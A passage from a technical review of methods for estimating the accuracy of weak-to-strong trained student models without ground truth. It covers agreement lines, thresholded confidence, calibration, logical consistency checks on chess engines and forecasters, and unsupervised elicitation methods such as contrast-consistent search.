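ALine-D could give the two students different accuracy estimates, but it might rank them in the wrong order. If most students in the comparison copy the supervisor, they will agree with one another on the hard tasks, and this agreement will raise their estimates. The student that corrects the supervisor will agree with the others less often and receive a lower estimate.

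The agreement line would also have to match the accuracy line, which requires the excess agreement between students to shrink in the right proportion on hard tasks. It seems more likely to grow, because the supervisor makes more mistakes on hard tasks for the students to copy. The estimates would then be too high.

Some evidence suggests that training methods differ in how well their students handle new data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training often left the student less accurate than its supervisors when the data changed. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on new data and matched or beat them on familiar data. If two methods do about equally well on familiar data but very differently on new data, a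 single line can't describe the students of both. Researchers would need a separate line for each training method, and labeled hard tasks to check whether fitting to agreement gives the right line.

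## Counting confident predictions to estimate accuracy

Confidence methods need only the student, unlike the methods described so far, which need several models or several copies of one. A classifier gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence on an input is the probability of the answer it chose. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so a drop in confidence on new data suggests a drop in accuracy.

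The simplest estimate is the student's average confidence. It equals accuracy if the student is calibrated, but neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. Another method, difference of confidences, is meant to correct for this. It starts with the student's accuracy on labeled familiar data and adds the change in average confidence from that data to the new data. If the student is 90% accurate on familiar data and its average confidence falls from 95% there to 88% on new data, the estimate is 83%.

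### The threshold rule

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident predictions instead of averaging them. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has two steps:

1. On labeled familiar data that the model did not train on, find the threshold that leaves a share of predictions equal to the error rate below it.
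2. On new data, report the share of predictions above that threshold as the model's accuracy.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of familiar inputs, and 10% of its predictions on those inputs have a confidence below 72%. The threshold is then 72%. If 25% of its predictions on new data fall below 72%, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

The threshold does not have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The share of predictions above it includes some confident mistakes and leaves out some correct answers that the model was unsure about, so

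estimated accuracy − true accuracy = confident mistakes − unconfident correct answers

where both terms on the right are shares of all inputs. Step 1 makes them equal on the familiar data. The estimate is correct on new data if they are still equal there, even if both have grown.

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classification. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points. Before measuring confidence, they used temperature scaling to correct the models' overconfidence on familiar data. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen using labels.

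| New data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Seed disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes, new photographs | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet classes, pictures from other sources | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects of familiar kinds, altered pictures | 16.1 | 15.6 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
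| Objects of unfamiliar kinds | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

These thresholded results use a version that scores each prediction by its negative entropy, which depends on the model's probabilities for all the classes. With two classes, negative entropy and confidence rank predictions in the same order, so they give the same estimate.

Thresholding had the smallest error in every row, but its estimate was still off by 18 points in the last one. In that row, the classes were the same as in training, but the pictures showed subtypes of those classes that the model had never seen.

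### Two accuracies for the same unlabeled data

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of every classifier under every kind of change. Even with complete knowledge of the familiar data and unlimited unlabeled new data, estimating accuracy also requires an assumption that determines how the right answers depend on the new inputs. Someone who knew how they depend on the inputs could build the best possible classifier, so in general estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the task.

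Two different changes in a population can produce identical unlabeled data but different accuracies, so a method that estimates accuracy correctly after one change must be wrong after the other. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a disease, and 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the healthy ones have a cough. A classifier that calls every coughing patient ill is right 80% of the time. Later, the share of patients with a cough rises from 60% to 78%. If the disease has become more common and its symptoms are unchanged, 80% of patients are now ill and the classifier is 86% accurate. If instead patients with a cough are as likely to be ill as before, and so are patients without one, its accuracy is 78%.

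Thresholding therefore also relies on an unstated assumption. Garg and colleagues identify a favourable case in a simple model where a classifier uses a reliable feature and a shortcut. The threshold gives the correct accuracy if only the shortcut's link to the right answer changes, but the estimate is too high if the reliable feature also covers a narrower range in the new data.

### Setting the threshold with weak labels

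Someone without ground truth might set the threshold with weak labels. The share of predictions below the threshold would then equal the student's rate of disagreement with its supervisor, so the accuracy estimate on similar data would be their rate of agreement.

Suppose a supervisor is 75% accurate and a student agrees with it on 80% of inputs. The student's accuracy is 75% if it is right on half of the inputs where they disagree, and 88% if it is right on about five in six of them. Thresholding gives an estimate of 80% in both cases. On data that differ from the weakly labeled data, it would at best predict how often the student agrees with the labels its supervisor would have given.

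As in line fitting, easy tasks with ground truth could serve as the familiar data, but confident mistakes and unconfident correct answers may no longer balance on hard tasks. Suppose the student is confident on 90 of 100 hard tasks, but 20 of those answers repeat its supervisor's mistakes and the other 70 are correct. If it also gets 5 of the remaining 10 tasks right, its true accuracy is 75%, but the estimate is 90%.

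### A loss that makes students more confident

Some training methods raise confidence directly. The best known is the auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, the added term behind their highest PGR on language tasks:

loss = (1 − α)·CE(f, w) + α·CE(f, h)

Here f is the student's probability for "yes", w is the supervisor's, and h is f rounded to 1 or 0. CE is cross-entropy, which is smallest when f matches the second quantity in the brackets. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The cutoff for rounding changes with each batch so that exactly half the examples count as "yes", because the team had balanced the classes.

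The loss is equivalent to training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)·w + α·h. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 40% (w = 0.4) and the student gives it 70%, which rounds to 1 (h = 1). Training on w alone would pull the student towards 40% and reverse its answer. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 85%, so the student becomes more confident in the answer it already had. The loss therefore helps the student avoid copying its supervisor's mistakes, but it also reinforces the student's own mistakes.

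With α at 0.75, every target is at least 75% or at most 25%. A student that matched its targets would therefore be at least 75% confident on every input, even on a task where it was guessing. Average confidence would then partly reflect the researcher's choice of α.

In the next example, the student is right on four of the five labeled inputs. Sharpening doubles its log-odds, which changes its confidence but not its answers.

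| | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on labeled inputs (%) | 95, 90, 80, 70, 60 | 99.7, 98.8, 94.1, 84.5, 69.2 |
| Threshold that leaves one in five below it | 65% | 77% |
| Confidence on new inputs (%) | 90, 80, 70, 60, 55 | 98.8, 94.1, 84.5, 69.2, 59.9 |
| Estimate from average confidence | 71% | 81% |
| Estimate from difference of confidences | 72% | 72% |
| Estimate from the original 65% threshold | 60% | 80% |
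| Estimate from the refitted threshold | 60% | 60% |

Average confidence rises by ten points although no answer has changed. The refitted threshold gives the same estimate as before because sharpening kept the predictions in the same order. Difference of confidences is also stable, but only because sharpening happened to raise both averages by about the same amount. A researcher who compares training methods should therefore refit the threshold for every student. This requires ground truth, but no new labels if all the students answer the same labeled questions. Refitting still does not guarantee a correct estimate, because real training with the confidence loss can change the order of predictions as well as the answers.

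Higher confidence also doesn't guarantee a better student. Burns and colleagues found that the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025), the loss changed the accuracy of GPT-2 students by −0.2 to +0.6 points. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight gain with α set to only 0.2, a value chosen to limit instability from small batches.

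### How well calibrated students are

Without labeled data to set a threshold, the main option is to use the student's average confidence as the estimate, and its reliability depends on the student's calibration. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang et al., 2025) measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE.

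They prove that a student's calibration error stays close to its supervisor's if their predictions are close. For two classes, the two ECEs differ by at most

√(1 − e^(−d))

where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's and the student's probabilities. If the supervisor always gives an answer 70% and the student gives it 63%, the limit is about 10 percentage points. If the student gives it 90%, the limit is 38 points. The guarantee is therefore weakest for students that depart most from their supervisors, which includes any student that improves on its supervisor by a large margin.

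Yao and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, to predict which of two replies people preferred in a dataset about harmlessness. Larger students tended to be less well calibrated. As supervisor size increased, the students' ECE first fell and then rose. Training for more epochs brought students' accuracy and ECE closer to their supervisor's, so they became better calibrated but less accurate. The largest GPT-2 student ended up less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model. Good calibration can therefore be a sign that a student has copied its supervisor.

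Average confidence gives a better estimate when a student exactly copies the probabilities of a calibrated supervisor. If the supervisor is 70% accurate, the student's average confidence is 70%, which is correct, whereas a threshold set with weak labels would give 100%. But people judging work they do not understand may be poorly calibrated supervisors.

A better-calibrated second model can sometimes correct an overconfident one without labels. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a strong model forecasts a 10% chance of an event in half of all cases and 70% in the others, or 40% on average. A weaker model that is known to be calibrated always forecasts 50%. The event must then happen half the time, so the strong model's forecasts can't all be right. The paper's method changes the strong model's forecasts as little as possible to remove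 such contradictions, and the paper proves that the forecasts improve whenever there is a contradiction to remove.

Kong and colleagues used pretrained language models to correct the confidence of instruction-tuned versions of the same models. On a set of exam questions, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 12.7 to 3.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, from 16.6 to 2.2 for Ministral-3-8B and from 25.3 to 13.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. A weak-to-strong student's own base model might also serve as the reference. But the guarantee assumes that the reference is calibrated, and they recommend using prior knowledge or a small labeled sample to choose it.

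### Confidence in longer answers

In the tasks above, the model assigns a probability to each answer in a fixed list. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before answering, and the probabilities of the individual words are a poor guide to whether the answer is right. One alternative is to sample several responses to the same question and measure how often the final answers agree, called self-consistency.

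Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, do this with only two responses per question. One pair of answers gives little information about a single question, but across many questions with similar confidence scores, the share of pairs that match estimates their average self-consistency. The method fits a rising step function from scores to matches, and afterwards needs only one response to give a confidence. The team reports substantially better calibration across nine reasoning models and five mathematics and question-answering tasks.

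The accompanying proof covers self-consistency, not correctness. At any given confidence level, the remaining error can be as large as the calibration error for self-consistency plus the gap between self-consistency and accuracy, and measuring that gap requires labels. A student that has learned a mistake from its supervisor may repeat it in every response and so be perfectly self-consistent. Self-consistency can also underestimate accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the frequency of a model's answers with a score read from its internal state and found that the score was much higher on 13.4% of questions. On those questions, answer frequency underestimated accuracy by 38 points, and a model trained to state that frequency as its confidence learned the same error.

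Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that self-consistency separated right answers from wrong ones much better than asking the model how confident it was. They tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 factual questions. Agreement among 16 responses was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 82.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 55.9% for confidence the model stated in words and 59.6% for the probability it gave to its answer being true. But even the agreement score had a typical calibration error of 25 percentage points.

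Accuracy is even harder to estimate from confidence when answers are long. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad et al., 2026) tested how well the probability of a whole response identifies unreliable answers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance. On short answers, the score was 0.57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 for Gemma-2-9B. On summaries and long medical answers, it was −0.01 and −0.10. If confidence is unrelated to quality, we have no reason to expect the share of confident answers to follow accuracy when the data change. This seriously limits the method's use in weak-to-strong training, which is meant for work such as very long programs.

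Classifiers trained on labeled examples to predict reliability from a model's internal state did better on long answers like those they were trained on, scoring up to 0.32. On other datasets, their scores mostly fell to about zero.

### Learning when to trust a weak label

Confidence can also help decide which weak labels a student should learn from. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70% to 80%. Two later methods do better by using ground truth from other tasks.

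The first method checks whether the student already knows the answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer labeled science questions, then trained it to predict which questions it would get right. On a new task, the student learns from its own answer when its predicted probability of being right exceeds 80%. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The table gives the PGR of students with a GPT-2 supervisor.

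| Task | Plain fine-tuning | Auxiliary confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | 46% | 61% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 4% | −11% | 15% |
| Commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA) | 21% | 27% | 35% |

The confidence loss reinforces the student's answers whether or not they are right, and on BoolQ it left the student less accurate than its supervisor. The selective method instead uses ground truth to train a predictor to identify which answers to reinforce, but the predictor does not transfer to every task. Given one question the student got right and one it got wrong, the predictor scored the first higher 89% of the time on SciQ, but only 48% of the time on school mathematics, slightly worse than chance. Training it on mathematics questions raised the mathematics figure to 69%.

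The second method predicts which of the supervisor's answers are correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on labeled questions to do this from the supervisor's internal state. They applied the network to other datasets and trained students only on the labels it rated most likely to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, these students gained 93% to 114% as much accuracy as students trained on the same number of correct labels. The figure was 12% to 91% for supervisor labels chosen at random and 18% to 94% for those on which the supervisor was most confident. On competition mathematics, students trained on the network's selections gained about 90% as much as those trained on correct labels. The network became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

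Trusted labels could also help estimate a student's accuracy. On the multiple-choice datasets, 98% of them were correct, so a student's agreement with them would be within two percentage points of its true accuracy on those questions. But the network may favour easy questions, as it did with chess puzzles, and a student's accuracy on easy questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on the rest.

The average trust score may be more useful, because it estimates the supervisor's accuracy, which the corrected three-model method requires. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust scores had an ECE of 3 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 11 to 14 on mathematics. In the earlier example with a 70%-accurate supervisor and an 85%-accurate student, overestimating the supervisor's accuracy by 3 points would raise the student's estimated accuracy to 90%. An 11-point overestimate would raise it to 104%,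 which is impossible.

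## Logical consistency checks on forecasters and other models

Confidence methods depend on a threshold or calibration that someone has to check with labels. Consistency checks need no labels because they look for contradictions in a model's answers. If a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of not winning it, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, whatever the result.

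### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed logical consistency checks for models whose answers people can't grade. A check needs questions related in a way people can verify, and the relation has to constrain the right answers even if nobody knows them.

The main test case was Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People can't determine the right score for most positions, but the rules of chess imply that some pairs of positions should have the same or almost the same score. The table shows how often the engine's scores differed.

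| Change to the position | Positions tested | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

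Large contradictions were rare but could be severe. In one position from a master-level game, the engine estimated Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%.

Stronger versions of the engine were more consistent. Giving the engine eight times as much search cut the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But the number found also depends on how the tester looks for them. On boards without pawns, an algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did.

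The team also found contradictions in language models. GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sporting record for a later year than for an earlier one, and GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the team added crimes to the suspect's criminal record. These contradictions prove that the models make mistakes, but do not measure their accuracy.

### Measuring contradictions in forecasts

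*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) tests whether less consistent forecasters are also less accurate. If they are, researchers could use consistency to compare forecasts of events still years away.

They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The trader replaces these with about 45% and 55%, which add up to 100%. On each question, the trader earns the natural logarithm of the new probability of the actual outcome divided by the old one. The total profit is

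if the event happens: ln(0.45/0.50) + ln(0.45/0.40) ≈ 0.01

if it does not: ln(0.55/0.50) + ln(0.55/0.60) ≈ 0.01

The 0.40 is the chance that the model's second forecast leaves for the event. In general, if the model gives the event a probability p and its opposite a probability q, the guaranteed profit is

−2·ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The profit is zero when the forecasts p and q add up to 1. The team counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% miss 100% by ten points and give a profit of about 0.06. The same gap gives a smaller profit when both forecasts are near 50%, because the logarithm penalises mistakes more heavily near 0% and 100%.

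A second measure, called frequentist, treats each forecast as the result of a limited number of simulations of the future. It expresses the size of a contradiction as a multiple of the random error those simulations would produce.

The study used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All were resolved in mid-2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o combined the questions into logically related groups, and each forecaster answered every question separately. The 15 forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, most of them tested both with and without written reasoning.

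The Brier score measures accuracy here. It is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table gives the correlation between the Brier score and each kind of contradiction, measured first by the trader's profit and then by the frequentist measure. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

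| Check | What consistent forecasts must satisfy | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 |
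| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than P or than Q, and at least P plus Q minus 100% | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as P and as Q, and at most their sum | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 |
| Double conditional | P times "Q if P" times "R if P and Q" equals "P, Q and R" | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 |
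| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by the chance of Q | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 |
| All ten together | | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 |

The two conditional checks tracked accuracy well on both sets of questions. Negation, the simplest check, tracked it well only on the forecasting-site questions. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on negation were, if anything, less accurate. Someone without the outcomes would not have known which checks to rely on.

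There were also few forecasters, at most 14 after Paleka and colleagues left out those with a Brier score worse than 0.25. Even if all 14 were independent, a correlation below about 0.53 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. Many were not independent, because they were the same model with and without written reasoning.

Part of the correlation probably arises because more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. The Brier score's correlation with the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, was 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined consistency measures correlated more strongly with the Brier score, but not strongly enough to establish that they add much to a general measure of capability. This matters for comparing training methods, because the students often have the same base model and similar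 general capability.

### A test on newer models

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. The paper combined all of a model's forecasts for a stock and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked. This profit is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

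In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, but 81.67% to the range that covers both. That is 3.34 points more than the 78.33% the two forecasts add up to. A trader who splits one dollar equally between the three bets is certain to gain a third of this gap, about 1.1 cents.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by profit and by Brier score had a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency, but only 32 differed clearly in accuracy. Consistency may therefore be easier to measure precisely than accuracy, which is useful when the two are correlated.

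A forecaster can be consistent without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Consistency also depended on details of the prompt. Telling GPT-OSS-120B that the user's phone battery was at 70% made its forecasts significantly less consistent, and so did adding a relevant news headline. Asking all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt removed almost every contradiction. A model given related questions together can make its answers fit one another without having any more information about the stock, so a fair comparison has to ask every model each question separately and in the same way.

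### Repairing the contradictions

If contradictions caused a large share of a forecaster's errors, removing the contradictions should improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks a model a question and some logically related ones, finds the consistent probabilities that the trader would choose, and returns the one for the original question. They applied it to GPT-4o-mini on the news questions. The table shows the average violation, measured as the trader's profit, before and after four rounds of repair.

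| Check repaired | Violation of that check | Violation of the conditional check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.062 → 0.131 | 0.030 → 0.046 | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.062 → 0.071 | 0.030 → 0.026 | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.062 → 0.040 | 0.030 → 0.017 | 0.185 → 0.173 |

Each repair improved consistency on the check it targeted, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. Repairing negation removed nearly all negation violations, but doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. The other two repairs slightly improved the Brier score.

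A repair can make individual forecasts worse because the trader's guaranteed profit is an improvement in the total score over all the related questions. In the example with 50% and 60%, the repair lowers the event's probability from 50% to 45%. If the event happens, that forecast is worse, and the whole gain comes from the question about its opposite. A model that handles negated questions badly would therefore make its original forecasts less accurate by averaging them with worse ones, which may be what happened here.

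Several checks are also easy to pass: a forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that training a model to be consistent could weaken the link between consistency and accuracy. Rewarding a model based on its own majority vote carries the same risk.

### What a contradiction proves

For yes-or-no answers, we can calculate exactly how much of the error rate a contradiction reveals. Suppose a model judges many statements and also the negation of each one. Let v be the share of pairs on which it contradicts itself, by accepting both statements or rejecting both. Exactly one of its two answers is then wrong. Let w be the share of pairs on which it is consistent but wrong both times. Its error rate over all the answers is

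error = v/2 + w

This is the agreement identity again, with the model's answers to the negated statements in place of a second model's answers. The share w is the joint error rate, which we can't observe without labels.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a contradiction (v) | 20% | 4% |
| Pairs consistently wrong (w) | 5% | 18% |
| True error rate | 15% | 20% |
| Error rate estimated from v, assuming independent errors | 11% | 2% |

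Model B contradicts itself much less often but makes more mistakes. The contradictions alone show only that Model A's error rate is at least 10% and Model B's is at least 2%. Such a minimum can still help in rejecting a student. If a student contradicts itself on 40% of pairs, it is wrong at least 20% of the time, even if it is poorly calibrated or its errors are correlated.

Mistakes learned from a supervisor tend to raise w. Suppose a supervisor labels every program with thorough comments as safe and as having no security flaw. A student that learns this rule will answer both questions wrong for an unsafe program with thorough comments, without contradicting itself. A random mistake usually affects only one of the two answers, so it adds to v. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students mostly dropped random errors, so training on weak labels could make a student more consistent while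 leaving the supervisor's systematic mistakes in place.

A student can become less consistent as it improves. If it corrects a learned mistake on the original statement but not on the negation, the pair moves from consistently wrong (w) to contradictory (v). When this happens on 10% of pairs, the error rate falls by five percentage points and the share of contradictions rises by ten. A researcher who selected for consistency would then choose the less accurate version of the student.

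Human supervisors can also be consistent and wrong. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked five people which of two blog posts a man was more likely to have written. Their answers were perfectly consistent, but only 60% were correct on the test posts. A student that copied these judgments perfectly would pass the consistency check and still be wrong 40% of the time.

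Adding related questions can turn some consistent mistakes into contradictions, but passing every logical check shows only that a model's answers fit some possible world, which may not be the real one.

### Logical constraints and agreement together

Consistency checks may be more informative when combined with agreement between models. Platanios and colleagues combined the two in 2017 with NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases into categories. Their constraints were that some categories exclude each other, so a phrase can't name both a city and an animal, and that some contain others, so every cat is also an animal.

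Their method treats both the right answers and the classifiers' error rates as unknowns. It uses rules such as "if this classifier is not making an error, its answer is right" and "if the right answer is 'city', a classifier that answers 'animal' is making an error". Each statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1, and the method looks for the values that break the rules least.

Constraints can also reduce the need to assume that most models beat chance. Agreement rates can't rule out that every answer is reversed. But if categories exclude each other, reversing the answers would put a single phrase in nearly all of them, violating the constraints.

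The team tested six classifiers on about 554,000 noun phrases. One version of the task had seven mutually exclusive categories, and the other had 11 categories with both kinds of constraint. The table gives the average gap between a classifier's estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, and the total number of places by which the estimated ranking was off. A random ranking would be off by a total of 11.7 places on average.

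| Method | Miss, 7 categories | Miss, 11 categories | Ranking error, 7 categories | Ranking error, 11 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with logical constraints | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Best method without constraints | 3.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Their earlier agreement method | 4.3 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 11.1 |

The earlier agreement method ranked the classifiers hardly better than chance, although it had ranked four classifiers correctly on other NELL data. The constraints clearly improved the error rate estimates, but they improved the ranking much less on the task with 11 categories.

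This approach would detect fewer of the mistakes that students learn from a supervisor. If a supervisor classifies whales as fish, it will label them "fish" and "animal" but not "mammal". These labels satisfy every constraint, and if all the students learn them, the students will also agree with each other.

### Searching a model for consistent answers

Researchers have also used consistency to look for correct answers inside a model. The best-known method is contrast-consistent search, from *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It turns each question into two texts, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and records the language model's internal activations for both. It then trains a linear probe to turn these activations into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each text is true. The probe learns without labels by minimizing

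loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 50% every time. Probabilities of 90% and 20% give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 50% and 50% give 0.25. The method assumes that few features in a language model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can make both terms of the loss zero. For example, both terms are zero for every question if p⁺ is 1 and p⁻ is 0 when the question contains an even number of words, and the reverse when it contains an odd number. In the notation above, the loss drives v towards zero and has no effect on w.

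The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Contrast-consistent search and two simpler methods then did no better than chance at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The simpler methods and many of the contrast-consistent probes had learned to detect which word had been added. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted Alice's opinion.

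A third experiment is closer to weak-to-strong training. The prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and so always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. It included examples of her answers, but not her answer for the text in question. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes still gave Alice's wrong answer on company texts, but were accurate on other topics. The two simpler methods mostly gave the right answer.

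Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions would not solve the problem. A capable model can represent what other people believe, and those beliefs are often consistent too. The same applies to the supervisor in weak-to-strong training, because the student has learned specifically to predict the supervisor's answers.

### Labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization, the main method in the paper by Wen and colleagues, searches for a whole set of labels instead of a probe. It gives each possible set the score

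score = α·(sum of the log probabilities of the labels) − (number of contradictions)

where the pretrained model predicts each label after seeing all the others, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours labels that follow a single pattern the model recognises. On its own, it would also favour giving every example the same label, which would be very easy to predict. The second term rules this out with simple constraints, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right. For comparisons, the constraint is that A can't be better than B if B is better than A, a check that researchers have also used as a training signal.

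There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, correcting any contradictions. It keeps a change that improves the score and sometimes keeps one that does not, though less often as the search goes on.

Llama 3 models trained on the resulting labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging maths solutions and recognising common misconceptions. They did better than models trained on human labels at judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. The method reached 80% accuracy on the blog posts, the same as with correct labels and 20 percentage points above the human annotators. The team also used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat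 and safety but worse on maths and coding.

These results show that the most coherent answers can be very accurate, but the method failed on a task designed to defeat it. The team imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then used the method to label which of two poems was better. It did no better than chance, because the pretrained model does not judge poems by whether they mention the sun. The labels can be accurate only if the model already applies the intended concept to the task.

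*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states this condition more generally. It argues that internal coherence maximization, debate between models and repeated training on a model's own answers all maximize the joint likelihood of the model's behaviours. It shows that maximizing this likelihood works when the pretrained model's prior is close to the process that produced the data. In preliminary experiments, coherence tracked truthfulness better than a language-model judge's verdicts did.

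Researchers could use such coherent labels in place of ground truth to grade a student. But the labels would come from a pretrained model. If that model is the student's own base model, the two are likely to share errors, which would make the student's accuracy look too high.

### Stress tests

The stress tests by Canavan and colleagues measured how much a competing feature harms these methods. They covered contrast-consistent search, a simpler probe and a prompting method that repeatedly relabels its own examples. In an earlier comparison, the prompting method had produced labels about as accurate as those of internal coherence maximization. The first task, which used Llama 3.1 8B, was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school maths problem.

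Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt included a character's agreement with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues think the character's opinion lowered accuracy more because it is more salient to the model. If training on weak labels makes the supervisor's opinion more salient to a student, these methods would be more likely to recover that opinion instead of the truth.

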